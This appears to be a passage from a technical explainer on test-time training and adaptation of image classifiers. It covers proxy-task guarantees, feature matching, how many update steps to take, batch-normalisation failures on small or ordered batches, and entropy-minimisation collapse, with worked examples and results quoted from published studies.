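For the same circles, the head still predicts "red" 90% of the time, but its predictions no longer depend on each circle's colour. Its accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The table gives the results for two main classes when every proxy label points to one of them with the same probability.

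| Probability that the proxy label gives the right main class | Worst case (Theorem 1) | Complete overfitting (Theorem 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Complete overfitting can help or harm, depending on the source model's accuracy under the shift. Ending at 82% is a large gain if the shift has reduced the source model to 50%, but a loss if the source model still gets 90% right. Overfitting also wastes information in this example, because answering "red" for every circle would be right 90% of the time.

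The third assumption is the most demanding because it requires the features to be back where the main head expects them. The toy picture shows what happens when they aren't, and the theorems guarantee nothing in that case. The theorems also fit the usual proxy tasks badly. In rotation prediction, a program picks the angle at random, so the angle carries no information about the object. With ten equally common classes, Theorem 1 guarantees nothing and Theorem 2 predicts 10% accuracy, yet rotation steps help on corrupted pictures. They help because ten steps are far too few to remove everything but the angle from the features.

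A contrastive loss treats every picture as its own class. A new test picture has no counterpart in the training data, so the assumption about each proxy class has no clear meaning for this loss. Liu and colleagues chose contrastive learning because its features are known to transfer well to recognition. The theorems motivate that choice but do not cover contrastive learning.

Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, reach a related bound through information theory. Let H(Y_m|Y_s) be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the main label Y_m once the proxy label Y_s is known. For two classes, and provided the updated features retain everything the proxy label reveals about the main one,

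lowest achievable error ≤ ½ H(Y_m|Y_s)

If a proxy label gives the right class with probability 0.9, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the class remain, and the lowest achievable error is at most 23%. With a probability of 0.7, 0.88 bits remain and the limit is 44%. These limits apply to the best possible classifier for the updated features. Test-time training keeps the old head, which may do much worse if the update has moved the information to where the head does not use it. The paper also gives a lower bound on the error, but it holds only if the features carry no more information about the main label than the proxy label does. Richer features would allow a smaller error.

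### Holding the feature distribution in place

TTT++ adds a penalty that keeps the features of the test inputs statistically similar to those of the training data, which is meant to make the third assumption roughly true.

1. After training, the developer computes the mean of the encoder's features over the training data and their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together. The developer does the same for the outputs of the proxy head and stores all four results with the model.
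2. During use, the program computes the same statistics for the test inputs.
3. It takes steps on the contrastive loss plus a weighted penalty for each of the two places:

penalty = ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²

Here μ and Σ are the stored mean and covariance, and μ′ and Σ′ are those of the test inputs. The model no longer needs the training data, which a developer may be unable to ship because of privacy or size.

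Small batches give poor estimates of a covariance matrix. A standard 50-layer network's encoder outputs 2,048 features, and Liu and colleagues think a good estimate needs at least a handful of images per class, or over 1,000 for CIFAR-100. They therefore keep a queue of feature vectors from recent batches, adding the newest batch and dropping the oldest. On foggy CIFAR-100 images, the error after matching was 40.3% with batches of 64, 37.0% with batches of 256, and 36.0% with batches of 64 and a queue of 16 batches.

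The table shows the average error on four tests. VisDA-C is a benchmark with 12 object classes in which a model trained on synthetic images has to classify real ones.

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 29.1 | 61.2 | 12.1 | 58.72 |
| Tent | 12.6 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 42.73 |
| Feature matching only | 11.9 | 35.8 | 12.1 | 39.58 |
| Contrastive loss only | 10.7 | 36.9 | 9.7 | 25.72 |
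| Both (TTT++) | 9.8 | 34.1 | 9.5 | 22.46 |

The full method had the lowest error on all four benchmarks, but on VisDA-C the contrastive loss alone accounted for 33 of the 36 points gained, and feature matching added 3.3. Severe overfitting to the proxy task, as in the two-moons example, was evidently not the main problem on these benchmarks. Replacing rotation with a more informative task also contributed much to the result. On CIFAR-10-C, rotation-based training had an error of 14.3%.

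Some classes did not benefit, which the averages do not show. On VisDA-C's real images of cars, the error was 30.6% without updates, 31.7% with TTT++, and 64.8% with feature matching but no contrastive loss. On knives, TTT++ lowered the error only from 99.0% to 83.3%, while feature matching alone lowered it to 56.6%.

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a cloud of points without regard to class. If all the red points in the toy picture swapped places with blue ones, both statistics would stay the same and every answer would change. Feature matching therefore depends on the proxy task to keep the classes apart. It can also go wrong when the mix of classes differs between training and use, because it then pulls a stream of mostly cats towards the statistics of a balanced training set. Liu and colleagues point out that low-order statistics may miss much of the structure of high-dimensional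 features.

The penalty also does not prevent harm on mild corruptions. When Barbeau and colleagues ran TTT++ on severe CIFAR-10-C, it raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 86.0% on defocus blur and from 92.4% to 88.9% on zoom blur. Accuracy also fell slightly on brightness changes and elastic distortion. Their baseline was an ordinary classifier without a proxy head, so joint training may have caused part of the drop.

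### Learning from a single picture

TTT++ needs many test inputs that share the same distribution shift, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues train on each picture separately. They divide the picture into 196 patches and make 128 copies, each with its own random mask. The model takes 20 gradient steps on the reconstruction error before it classifies the whole picture.

This improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The gains ranged from 0.8 points for brightness, where the frozen model already had 68.3% accuracy, to 19.1 points for elastic distortion. Accuracy also rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. The gains were only 0.2 to 1.2 points for classifying gender in a century of school yearbook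 portraits.

Gandelsman and colleagues explain these gains as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is systematic error, which a frozen model has because its training data do not represent the shifted pictures. Variance is error due to chance in a small sample. A model trained from scratch on the single test picture would have no bias towards the old data, but its variance would be very high. Test-time training adjusts the trained weights slightly, so it falls between these two extremes.

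They prove that some intermediate point is best in a simplified linear setting. An input x is a list of d numbers with a known covariance matrix Σ. Its correct answer is y = w u₁·x, where w is a known number and u₁ is the direction in which the inputs vary most. The variance in every other direction is the same. At test time an unknown rotation R corrupts the input to x̃ = Rx. The frozen model ignores the corruption and predicts w u₁·x̃. The updated model first mixes the training covariance with the test input:

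M(α) = (1 − α) Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

It then finds the direction v₁ in which M varies most, and predicts ŷ = w v₁·x̃. The number α sets how much the model relies on the test input. At α = 0 it is the frozen model, and at α = 1 it no longer uses the training data. The theorem states that for some α above zero, the average error |ŷ − y| over corrupted test inputs is strictly smaller than at α = 0.

In this two-dimensional example, the update can help one input and harm another. Suppose w = 1, the inputs have variance 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and the correct answer is the first coordinate.

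| Input | Corruption | Correct answer | α = 0 (frozen) | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | rotated by 40° | 3 | 2.30 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| (1, 2) | none | 1 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.24 |

The first input lies along the main direction, so the rotation has shrunk its first coordinate, and the update recovers much of the loss. The second input is clean but unusual, with a second coordinate two standard deviations from the mean. The update responds to this chance deviation as if the shift had caused it, and spoils an answer that was exactly right. In this model the new direction always turns towards the test input, so the prediction can never shrink in magnitude. That helps on average because rotating a typical input tends to shrink its component along the main direction.

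The theorem shows that a good α exists, but a user without labels cannot find it. The theorem also covers only averages, as the second row of the table illustrates. For simplicity, it replaces masked reconstruction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance and is equivalent to reconstructing the whole input through a narrow linear layer. Gandelsman and colleagues considered the two methods closely related.

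*The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) compares PCA with masked reconstruction on inputs that contain one weak shared pattern plus independent noise in every coordinate. PCA picks the directions with the most variance, even if that variance is just the noise of a single very noisy coordinate. Masked reconstruction predicts hidden coordinates from visible ones, so it uses only correlations between different coordinates, and independent noise produces none. If some coordinates are much noisier than others, PCA can miss the shared pattern entirely, no matter how large the fixed ratio of examples to coordinates is. Masked reconstruction finds it once there are enough examples. When the noise is equal in every coordinate, the paper's calculations give both methods the same threshold for finding the pattern.

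The 2022 theorem assumes equal variance in all the minor directions, and in that case the two agree. The replacement is therefore harmless within the theorem, but the theorem probably understates what masking can do on real pictures with uneven noise. Medina Moreira and colleagues studied pretraining on many examples, so their result does not establish how masking behaves with one. They also found that drawing new masks reduces the number of examples that pretraining needs. At test time, the 128 masks similarly vary the reconstruction task, but they all hide parts of the same picture, so its peculiarities remain.

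### The number of steps

A deep network has no explicit α. Its information about the training data is in its starting weights, and the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of steps determine how far it moves from them. Gandelsman and colleagues compared two optimisers on ImageNet-C, each at its best learning rate. With AdamW, which was also used to pretrain the model, accuracy rose and then fell within ten steps. Stopping at the peak would require labelled data from the new distribution, which is not available at test time. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), accuracy was still rising after 20 steps on every corruption, and they stopped there only to save computation.

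AdamW moves most of the network further from the source model than SGD does, probably because it rescales the step for each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights that matter little to the reconstruction then move about as far as weights that matter a lot. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

After 500 steps of SGD, the reconstruction error had fallen only from 0.63 to 0.58, while the classification loss had fallen from 4.81 to 2.36. This is encouraging, but it comes from one example picture, and the accuracy curves end at step 20, so accuracy under SGD may peak later.

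Other models perform best after very few steps. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that overall scores were highest after two steps on each of three tasks. More steps lowered the overall scores, particularly on rephrased questions and reasoning about context. Scores on restyled images hardly depended on the number of steps. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting on ambiguous inputs and wording, and offers a variant that chooses the number of steps separately for each input.

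Wakayama (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training*, derives how the best number of steps depends on noise. The setting differs from the others in this section because the model learns from labelled examples in its prompt, and the analysis replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights. The model has to learn a correction to its predictions, but it observes the correction only with noise. Along one direction in the data, T gradient steps learn the fraction

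g = 1 − (1 − ρλ)^T

of what the model observes, where ρ is a scaled step size and λ measures how strongly the trainable weights affect that direction. The steps learn the noise at the same rate as the signal. If the true correction has variance 1, the expected squared error is therefore (1 − g)² + g² × noise variance. The first part is bias, which shrinks with every step, and the second is variance, which grows. The table works this out for ρλ = 0.1.

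| Noise variance | No update | 1 step | 7 steps | 23 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.95 | 8.31 |

The best number of steps is different in each row. Seven steps are about right for moderate noise, too few for clean data, and nearly three times worse than no update when the noise is heavy. A fixed number of steps chosen on clean examples will therefore do the most damage on the noisiest inputs. Wakayama proposes choosing the number of steps for each prompt according to how well the resulting model accounts for the labelled examples in it. A self-supervised update has no labelled examples, but it could apply the same idea to the self-supervised loss. That would protect only against fitting noise in the proxy task, and the features could still drift away from the main task.

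### A better proxy score is not always a better model

The self-supervised loss may not show when to stop updating. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) found that adding layers to masked autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 reduced the reconstruction error, but a lower error did not imply higher accuracy for a simple classifier trained on the frozen features. The best decoder for classification was much shallower than the best one for reconstruction. These results compare pretrained models, so reconstruction error could still be a good guide during a short run of updates on a single picture, as it was in the 500-step example.

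The choice of proxy task also affects how often updates do harm. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' tests on vision-language models, rotation training raised all 20 scores. TLM, which trains the model to assign a higher probability to the text of the user's question, lowered six of them, including a drop of 0.6 points on MMVet for the largest model. A question such as "what colour is the car?" contains little information about the picture, so fitting its wording does little to help the model answer it. Because the differences were small, the number of scores that fell is more informative than the size of any one change.

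Medical records make the problem harder, because some measurements matter far more than others. Lu and Nemati predicted which intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who needed a ventilator above one who did not, given here as a percentage. They trained on records from one hospital and tested on later patients from the same hospital, patients from a second hospital, and the public dataset MIMIC-IV.

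At both hospitals, Tent, the original test-time training, TTT++ and two related methods all did worse than the frozen model. At the first hospital, the frozen model scored 84.0 and the five methods scored between 82.2 and 82.6. Its test patients came from the same hospital as the training data, so the updates had little shift to correct. On MIMIC-IV, where the frozen model scored only 75.3, two of the five gained about a point and the other three gained nothing.

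Lu and Nemati's own method hides some of a patient's measurements and trains the model to fill them in. It hides a measurement more often if the ventilator prediction depends strongly on it, which ties the proxy task to the main one. It also pulls the features towards four typical patient profiles learned in training, a version of feature matching that works for a single patient. After five steps per patient, it scored 85.0, 84.1 and 77.2 on the three test sets, compared with 84.0, 83.8 and 75.3 for the frozen model. Lu and Nemati report very small standard errors, but these come from repeating the updates 20 times on the same patients. Only 104 patients in the first test set needed a ventilator, so the one-point gain there could be due to chance.

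## Why do small or unusual batches break models with batch normalisation?

A model with batch normalisation can fail even before the first gradient step, when a method such as Tent replaces its stored statistics with those of the test batch. This corrects well for a distribution shift if the batch is large, its images all have the same corruption, and its classes are well mixed. Otherwise the new statistics are wrong, and every normalisation layer uses them to rescale its inputs.

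### A worked example

A classifier that separates animals from vehicles might have a channel that responds to fur. On clean training pictures, half of them animals, the channel's values could, for example, average 8 over an animal picture and 2 over a vehicle picture, with a standard deviation of 4 within each picture. The mean over all training values is then 5 and the variance is 25, of which 16 comes from variation within pictures and 9 from the difference between animals and vehicles. The batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is also 5, so animals average +0.6 and vehicles −0.6. Later layers learn to treat a positive value as a sign of an animal.

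Suppose fog halves every value in the channel. Animals average 4, vehicles average 1, and the standard deviation within a picture is 2. The values passed to the later layers depend on where the normalisation statistics come from.

| Source of the statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | Foggy animal | Foggy vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | 5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 64 foggy pictures, half of them animals | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
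| The picture alone | 4 or 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 foggy pictures, all animals or all vehicles | 4 or 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 foggy and 32 clean pictures, half of each animals | 3.75 | 4.15 | +0.06 | −0.66 |

With the stored statistics, the model classifies a foggy animal as a vehicle. Normalising with the well-mixed batch restores the original values exactly. A picture normalised alone always averages zero, because the layer subtracts the picture's own mean, so the evidence of fur disappears. A large batch doesn't help if all its pictures show the same kind of thing. In the last row, the statistics fit neither the foggy nor the clean pictures, and a foggy animal's value is barely positive.

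Batches of intermediate size give noisy statistics. If the program draws n foggy pictures at random, chance differences in the share of animals move the normalised values by roughly 0.6/√n. The shift is 0.075 for 64 pictures, but for four it is 0.3, which is half the size of the signal. The many positions within one picture hardly reduce this error, since they all show the same object. In a real network, this error arises in every normalisation layer, and each layer passes its distorted output to the next.

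### Damage without a gradient step

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how many pictures the new statistics need. They tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet-C and scored it by mean corruption error, which averages the error over all corruptions and severities relative to that of an older network, AlexNet. The score was 76.7% with the stored statistics and 62.2% with statistics from a large sample of pictures with the same corruption. A batch needed about 8 pictures to beat the stored statistics, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32.

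Shuffling all corruptions and severities together removed almost all the benefit of recomputing the statistics. The plain error rate was 61.1% with the stored statistics and 60.9% with new ones. On clean ImageNet pictures there was no shift to correct, so larger batches only brought the model back towards the accuracy it had with its stored statistics.

An ordered stream does more harm. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions of the same model: the source model, one that recomputed its statistics from batches of 64 without any gradient step, and Tent. It tested them on streams in random order and on streams in which neighbouring inputs tended to belong to the same class. It also used recorded streams in their natural order, consisting of driving scenes with added rain (KITTI) and body-sensor and smartphone data from people going about their day (HARTH and ExtraSensory).

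| Error (%) | Source model | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, random order | 42.3 | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, clustered by class | 42.3 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-C, random order | 86.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-C, sorted by class | 86.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| KITTI | 12.3 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| HARTH | 62.6 | 68.6 | 64.1 |
| ExtraSensory | 50.2 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the same procedure halved the error when test inputs arrived in random order and raised it by 31 points when they were clustered. In the five ordered streams, Tent's gradient step changed the error by less than five points in either direction, so most of the damage came from the normalisation statistics. Zhou and colleagues had found that clustering also makes the entropy gradient less useful, but these results show that a model can fail without using that gradient.

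The KITTI result is the most worrying for practical use. The source model got nearly 88% of the objects right, and the new statistics almost tripled its error. Long runs of one class are normal on a road, since a car on a motorway mostly meets other cars.

### Batch, group and layer normalisation compared

Group and layer normalisation do not depend on the batch, so Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested whether models with these layers adapt more safely. They ran test-time training and Tent on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) with layer normalisation.

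They varied the batch size, the mixture of corruptions and the order of the classes, one at a time. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, before and after Tent.

| Accuracy (%), source model → Tent | ResNet-50, batch norm. | ResNet-50, group norm. | Transformer, layer norm. |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture at a time | 18.0 → 0.1 | 30.6 → 21.5 | 29.9 → 47.7 |
| 15 corruptions mixed | 18.0 → 2.3 | 30.6 → 13.4 | 29.9 → 16.5 |
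| Pictures in class order | 18.0 → 2.1 | 30.6 → 22.0 | 29.9 → 47.3 |

Under the usual benchmark conditions, with one corruption at a time and shuffled batches of 64, Tent raised the batch-normalised network's accuracy from 18.0% to 42.6%. When Tent was given one image at a time, the network's accuracy was 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

The group-normalised network also lost accuracy in all three conditions. Its statistics do not depend on the batch, so the gradient steps must be responsible, and entropy minimisation can drive a model into collapse. Results under milder corruption help to separate the two causes. At severity 3, with single pictures, Tent raised the accuracy of the group-normalised network from 54.0% to 55.2% and that of the transformer from 53.8% to 69.2%, but the batch-normalised network still fell from 39.7% to 0.2%. Milder corruption makes the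 entropy signal more reliable but does not improve statistics computed from one picture.

With mixed corruptions at severity 3, Tent slightly improved the batch-normalised network's accuracy, from 39.7% to 41.1%, but reduced the group-normalised network's accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1%. A model that doesn't depend on the batch does not always do better than one with batch normalisation.

Larger batches did not solve the problem of mixed corruptions either. At severity 5, increasing the batch size from 64 to 1,024 images raised Tent's accuracy on the batch-normalised network from 2.3% to 16.4%, still below the source model's 18.0%. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the average over all corruptions, but that average is wrong for each of them.

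The transformer's good results may come as much from its architecture and training as from layer normalisation. Niu and colleagues tested Tent on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalisation, using images sorted by class. Tent lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 29.4% at severity 5 but raised it slightly at severity 3, from 65.4% to 67.5%. Under fog at severity 5, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 6.6%.

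Test-time training needs a rotation head, which none of these networks had, so Niu and colleagues added one to each pretrained network and trained only the head. At test time they made 20 altered copies of each image. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, test-time training raised the group-normalised network's accuracy from 18.0% to between 40.5% and 41.1% for batch sizes from 1 to 16. The batch-normalised network improved from 2.2% to 21.2% even with one image at a time, because the 20 copies formed a small batch.

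On the transformer, the accuracy of test-time training varied widely between three runs that presented the images in different orders. The same spread appeared with mixed corruptions and with uneven classes. Three runs are too few to tell how often a bad order would occur, but a single run could make the method look much better or worse than it is. Niu and colleagues concluded that, at least for these networks, test-time training works better with group normalisation and Tent works better with layer normalisation.

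### Repairs and their costs

A program can build a batch from one picture by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. MEMO, one of the methods in the 2023 comparison, makes 64 altered copies of each picture, trains the model to give one confident answer across them, and then restores the original weights. On single pictures at severity 5, it raised accuracy from 18.0% to 23.9% for the batch-normalised network, from 30.6% to 31.2% for the group-normalised one, and from 29.9% to 39.1% for the transformer. Mixing corruptions or ordering pictures by class made almost no difference, because no picture affects the next.

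MEMO took 55,980 seconds, or more than 15 hours, to process 50,000 pictures on one graphics processor, while Tent took 110 seconds. MEMO also learns nothing from earlier pictures. Copies of one picture cannot supply a mixture of classes, so in the worked example, twenty copies of a foggy animal would still average about zero.

Another option is to use a sliding window, which computes the statistics and the update from the current picture and the last few dozen. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, using a batch-normalised ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise at severity 5. The source model got 2.2% right, and Tent with single pictures got 0.1%. Tent reached 28.1% with a window of 32 earlier pictures and 29.5% with 64, about as much as with ordinary batches of 64. They report only minor overhead.

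The device has to store a window of recent inputs, which may be unacceptable if those inputs are private. The window also has to resemble a well-mixed batch. On a motorway it would fill up with cars, and after a change of weather it would contain two kinds of shift. This experiment used a single corruption, so it tested neither case.

Gong and colleagues use a class-balanced memory of 64 inputs to handle test inputs that arrive grouped by class. When the memory is full and a new input's class is not the most common one in it, the new input replaces a random member of the most common class. Because the inputs have no labels, the method uses the model's predictions to count the classes. With ordinary batch normalisation, this memory reduced the error on clustered CIFAR-10-C to 27.5%, close to the 25.8% it reached when inputs arrived in random order.

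They combined the memory with a modified layer that predicts from one input at a time. This layer keeps the stored mean unless the picture's own mean differs from it by more than four standard errors, and then shifts it only by the excess. It treats the variance the same way. Together, the two parts had an error of 21.1% on the clustered stream and 20.1% in random order. They also beat the source model on all three recorded streams, with an error of 10.9% on KITTI. However, the developer has to put the modified layer into the network before training, so the full method cannot be used on a model that is already trained.

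**Mixing old and new statistics.** Schneider and colleagues treat the stored statistics as if they came from N extra pictures. For a batch of n test pictures,

mean used = N/(N + n) · stored mean + n/(N + n) · test mean

and the same weights apply to the variance. With N = 16 and a single test picture, the stored statistics get 16/17 of the weight. This lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%, about a third of the gain available from a large sample. For batches below 32, they suggest a value of N between 8 and 128.

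Mixing old and new statistics limits both the gain and the damage. If the layer in the worked example weights them equally, animals in a well-mixed foggy batch come out at +0.06 instead of +0.6, which is a much weaker correction. When each batch contains only one kind, animals come out at −0.13 and vehicles at −0.52. Both are still on the vehicle side, but the layer no longer erases the difference between them. The best N depends on the size of the shift and on how representative the batch is, and neither is known during use.

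Instead of staying fixed, the weight can increase as evidence accumulates. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) does this for a system that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. A running average over recent batches has a similar purpose, but it can still fail on ordered streams. In tests by Gong and colleagues, it left the error on clustered CIFAR-10-C at 63.6%, compared with 42.3% for the source model, but cut the error on clustered CIFAR-100-C from 66.6% to 49.6%.

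A developer can also train with group normalisation from the start, but the model then loses the large gain that batch normalisation gets from new statistics when a shift is steady. In experiments by Schneider and colleagues, a group-normalised ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 72.4%, compared with 76.7% for the batch-normalised network with its stored statistics and 62.2% for the same network with new ones. On shuffled corruptions, group normalisation did better, with an error rate of 57.3% compared with 60.9% for batch normalisation with new statistics. The better choice therefore depends on the stream of test inputs, and the developer has to make it before training.

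### When strangers share a batch

An online service may put requests from different people into one batch. If the model computes its normalisation statistics from that batch, one person's input can affect another person's answer. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this by placing a small number of malicious inputs in a batch to change the model's predictions for other users' unaltered inputs.

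*MedBN* (2024) proposes a defence for batches that contain such inputs. Its main tests assume an attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method, the defence, and even the correct labels in the batch, which is more than most attackers would know. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a more realistic case, in which hostile and ordinary users query the same continually updated model and the attacker does not have the ordinary users' inputs. In this case, harm can also pass from one user to another through the updated weights. Changing the normalisation layer would stop harm that passes through shared statistics, but not harm that passes through the weights.

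### How much of the problem remains

Most current large models, including language models and vision transformers, use layer normalisation or a close variant such as RMSNorm, which rescales values without subtracting a mean. A single input or an ordered stream cannot corrupt their normalisation statistics in the way described above.

Batch normalisation is still common in smaller convolutional networks and in the experiments that provide much of the field's evidence. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that models which updated their statistics generally did better over long streams than models which kept them fixed. The main test protocol in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) forbids using statistics from the evaluation batch, so a method gets the same score whether or not the batches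 are mixed.

Some newer methods can adapt batch-normalised networks one picture at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) pulls each picture's features towards a fixed target for its predicted class. It computes the targets from the source model before any test data arrive, so the loss needs no batch statistics. When the model was reset for each corruption and pictures came in random order, the method averaged 73.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 62.2% on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, against 46.7% and 25.8% for Tent. Two other recent methods, ReCAP and SaTeen, reached only about 2% on CIFAR-100-C, so new methods can still fail on batch-normalised networks.

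Replacing batch normalisation does not make those methods safe either. Hwang and colleagues ran ReCAP, SaTeen and DeYO on a group-normalised ResNet-50 under fog, 100 times each with different random orders. Accuracy fell below 5% in 33, 62 and 66 runs respectively. Those failures must have come from the gradient steps.

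## Why can a few noisy inputs make a model predict one class for everything?

Entropy minimisation can make a network predict one class for every input, even when its normalisation does not depend on the batch, because each gradient step makes the model's current predictions more confident, whether they are right or wrong. All inputs share the weights that change, so updates from a few inputs that lean towards one class can push the predictions for other inputs towards it too.

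### The push towards the current answer

A model with two classes, A and B, is enough to show the mechanism. The network computes one raw score z, the logit, and converts it into the probability of class A, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive logit gives the answer A and a negative one the answer B. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit is

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

A gradient step therefore changes the logit by an amount proportional to z · p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is always positive, positive logits rise and negative logits fall, regardless of the correct label.

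| Confidence in the current answer | 50% | 60% | 82% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the push on the logit | 0 | 0.097 | 0.224 | 0.198 | 0.045 | 0.007 |

The gradient from an input is zero when the model is completely undecided and largest when its confidence is near 82%. A noisy picture that the model misclassifies with 80% confidence therefore influences the update almost as much as any picture can. The gradient shrinks again as the model approaches certainty, so a model that has become certain of one answer for every input receives almost no gradient that could correct it.

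With more classes, a step changes the logit of class k in proportion to p_k(ln p_k + H), where H is the entropy of the prediction. The change is positive only for classes whose probability exceeds e^(−H), and it is largest for the class the model already ranks first.

Now suppose several pictures share one weight, a number the model adds to every logit, and the program can change nothing else. On clean data, five pictures of class A each have a logit of +2 and five of class B each have −2, so the model is 88% confident in the right answer for every picture. A distribution shift then raises all the logits by the same amount, and the program takes small steps to reduce the summed entropy.

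| Situation | Push from A pictures | Push from B pictures | Push from noisy pictures | Net push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 1 | +0.68 | −0.98 | none | −0.31 | the steps undo the shift |
| Shift of 1.7 | +0.44 | −0.37 | none | +0.07 | every answer becomes A |
| Shift of 1 and two noisy pictures with logit +1.5 | +0.68 | −0.98 | +0.45 | +0.14 | every answer becomes A |

With a shift of 1, the B pictures have a logit of −1 and push strongly, while the model is too certain about the A pictures, at +3, for them to push much. The steps lower all the logits and repair the model, which is how entropy minimisation can help. With a shift of 1.7, all ten answers are still right when the updates begin, but the B pictures are at −0.3 and push too weakly to balance the A pictures.

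The model classifies both noisy pictures as A with 82% confidence, and their push reverses the direction of the steps, which turns a repairable shift into a collapse. With only one such picture, the net push would have been −0.08. The example assumes that the noisy pictures all lean the same way, and if they leaned in different directions, their pushes would largely cancel.

The collapse can't be detected from the loss. The average entropy of the ten clean pictures is 0.37 in the repaired model and approaches zero in the collapsed model, so the collapsed model has the lower loss.

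### A bias that exists before the first step

Real networks show the same two outcomes. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*) counted how often a group-normalised ResNet-50 chose its most over-predicted class before and after entropy minimisation. They used ImageNet-C and a medical task in which a network trained on tissue images from one hospital detects tumours in images from another.

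| Test | Over-predicted answer | True share | Share before updates | Share after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The updates corrected a moderate bias at hospital 4 and turned a strong one at hospital 5 into complete collapse. The model already labelled a quarter of the foggy pictures "geyser" before any update, perhaps because fog resembles a geyser's steam.

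Nielen and colleagues explain this by how a shift changes the features. The shift moves the clusters of different classes together and pushes some of them across the classifier's decision boundary. The updates change only normalisation parameters in the encoder, so the boundary does not move. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster on the wrong side instead of splitting it. Four cases cannot show how strong the bias has to be before updates make it worse. The worked example suggests that there is no single threshold, because noisy inputs can make the bias grow when it otherwise would not have.

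### Gradients that spike and then vanish

Niu and colleagues (2023) recorded what happens as a network collapses by running Tent on a group-normalised ResNet-50 with shuffled images under Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the predictions stayed varied and the gradient norm stayed in a steady range. At severity 5, the network gradually assigned all images to one class. As this began, the gradient norm suddenly grew and then fell to almost zero.

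The formula explains the fall in the gradient, because near-certain predictions have almost no gradient, but it does not explain the spike. The gradient at each logit is bounded, with a maximum size of 0.224 in the two-class case. A much larger gradient on the weights must therefore come from contributions that add up instead of cancelling, or from logits that have become very sensitive to the weights. Niu and colleagues concluded that some noisy images produce large gradients that disturb the model and lead to collapse. Their recordings show that large gradients and collapse occur together, but not which comes first.

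### SAR

No single cut-off works for skipping pictures with large gradients, because gradient lengths differ so much between models and corruptions. Niu and colleagues use entropy as a stand-in, since it always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, entropy and gradient length are related. If the model gives one class 50% and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is 4.15 and the push on the top logit is 1.73. If it gives one class 82% and a single rival 18%, the entropy is 0.47 and the push is 0.22.

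Their method, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation), updates only the scales and shifts of normalisation layers. For each batch it proceeds as follows.

1. The model makes its predictions, and the program computes the entropy of each.
2. The program drops every picture whose entropy is above 0.4 × ln 1,000, about 2.76.
3. For the remaining pictures it computes the gradient and moves the weights a distance of 0.05 uphill, to the nearby point where the entropy is roughly highest.
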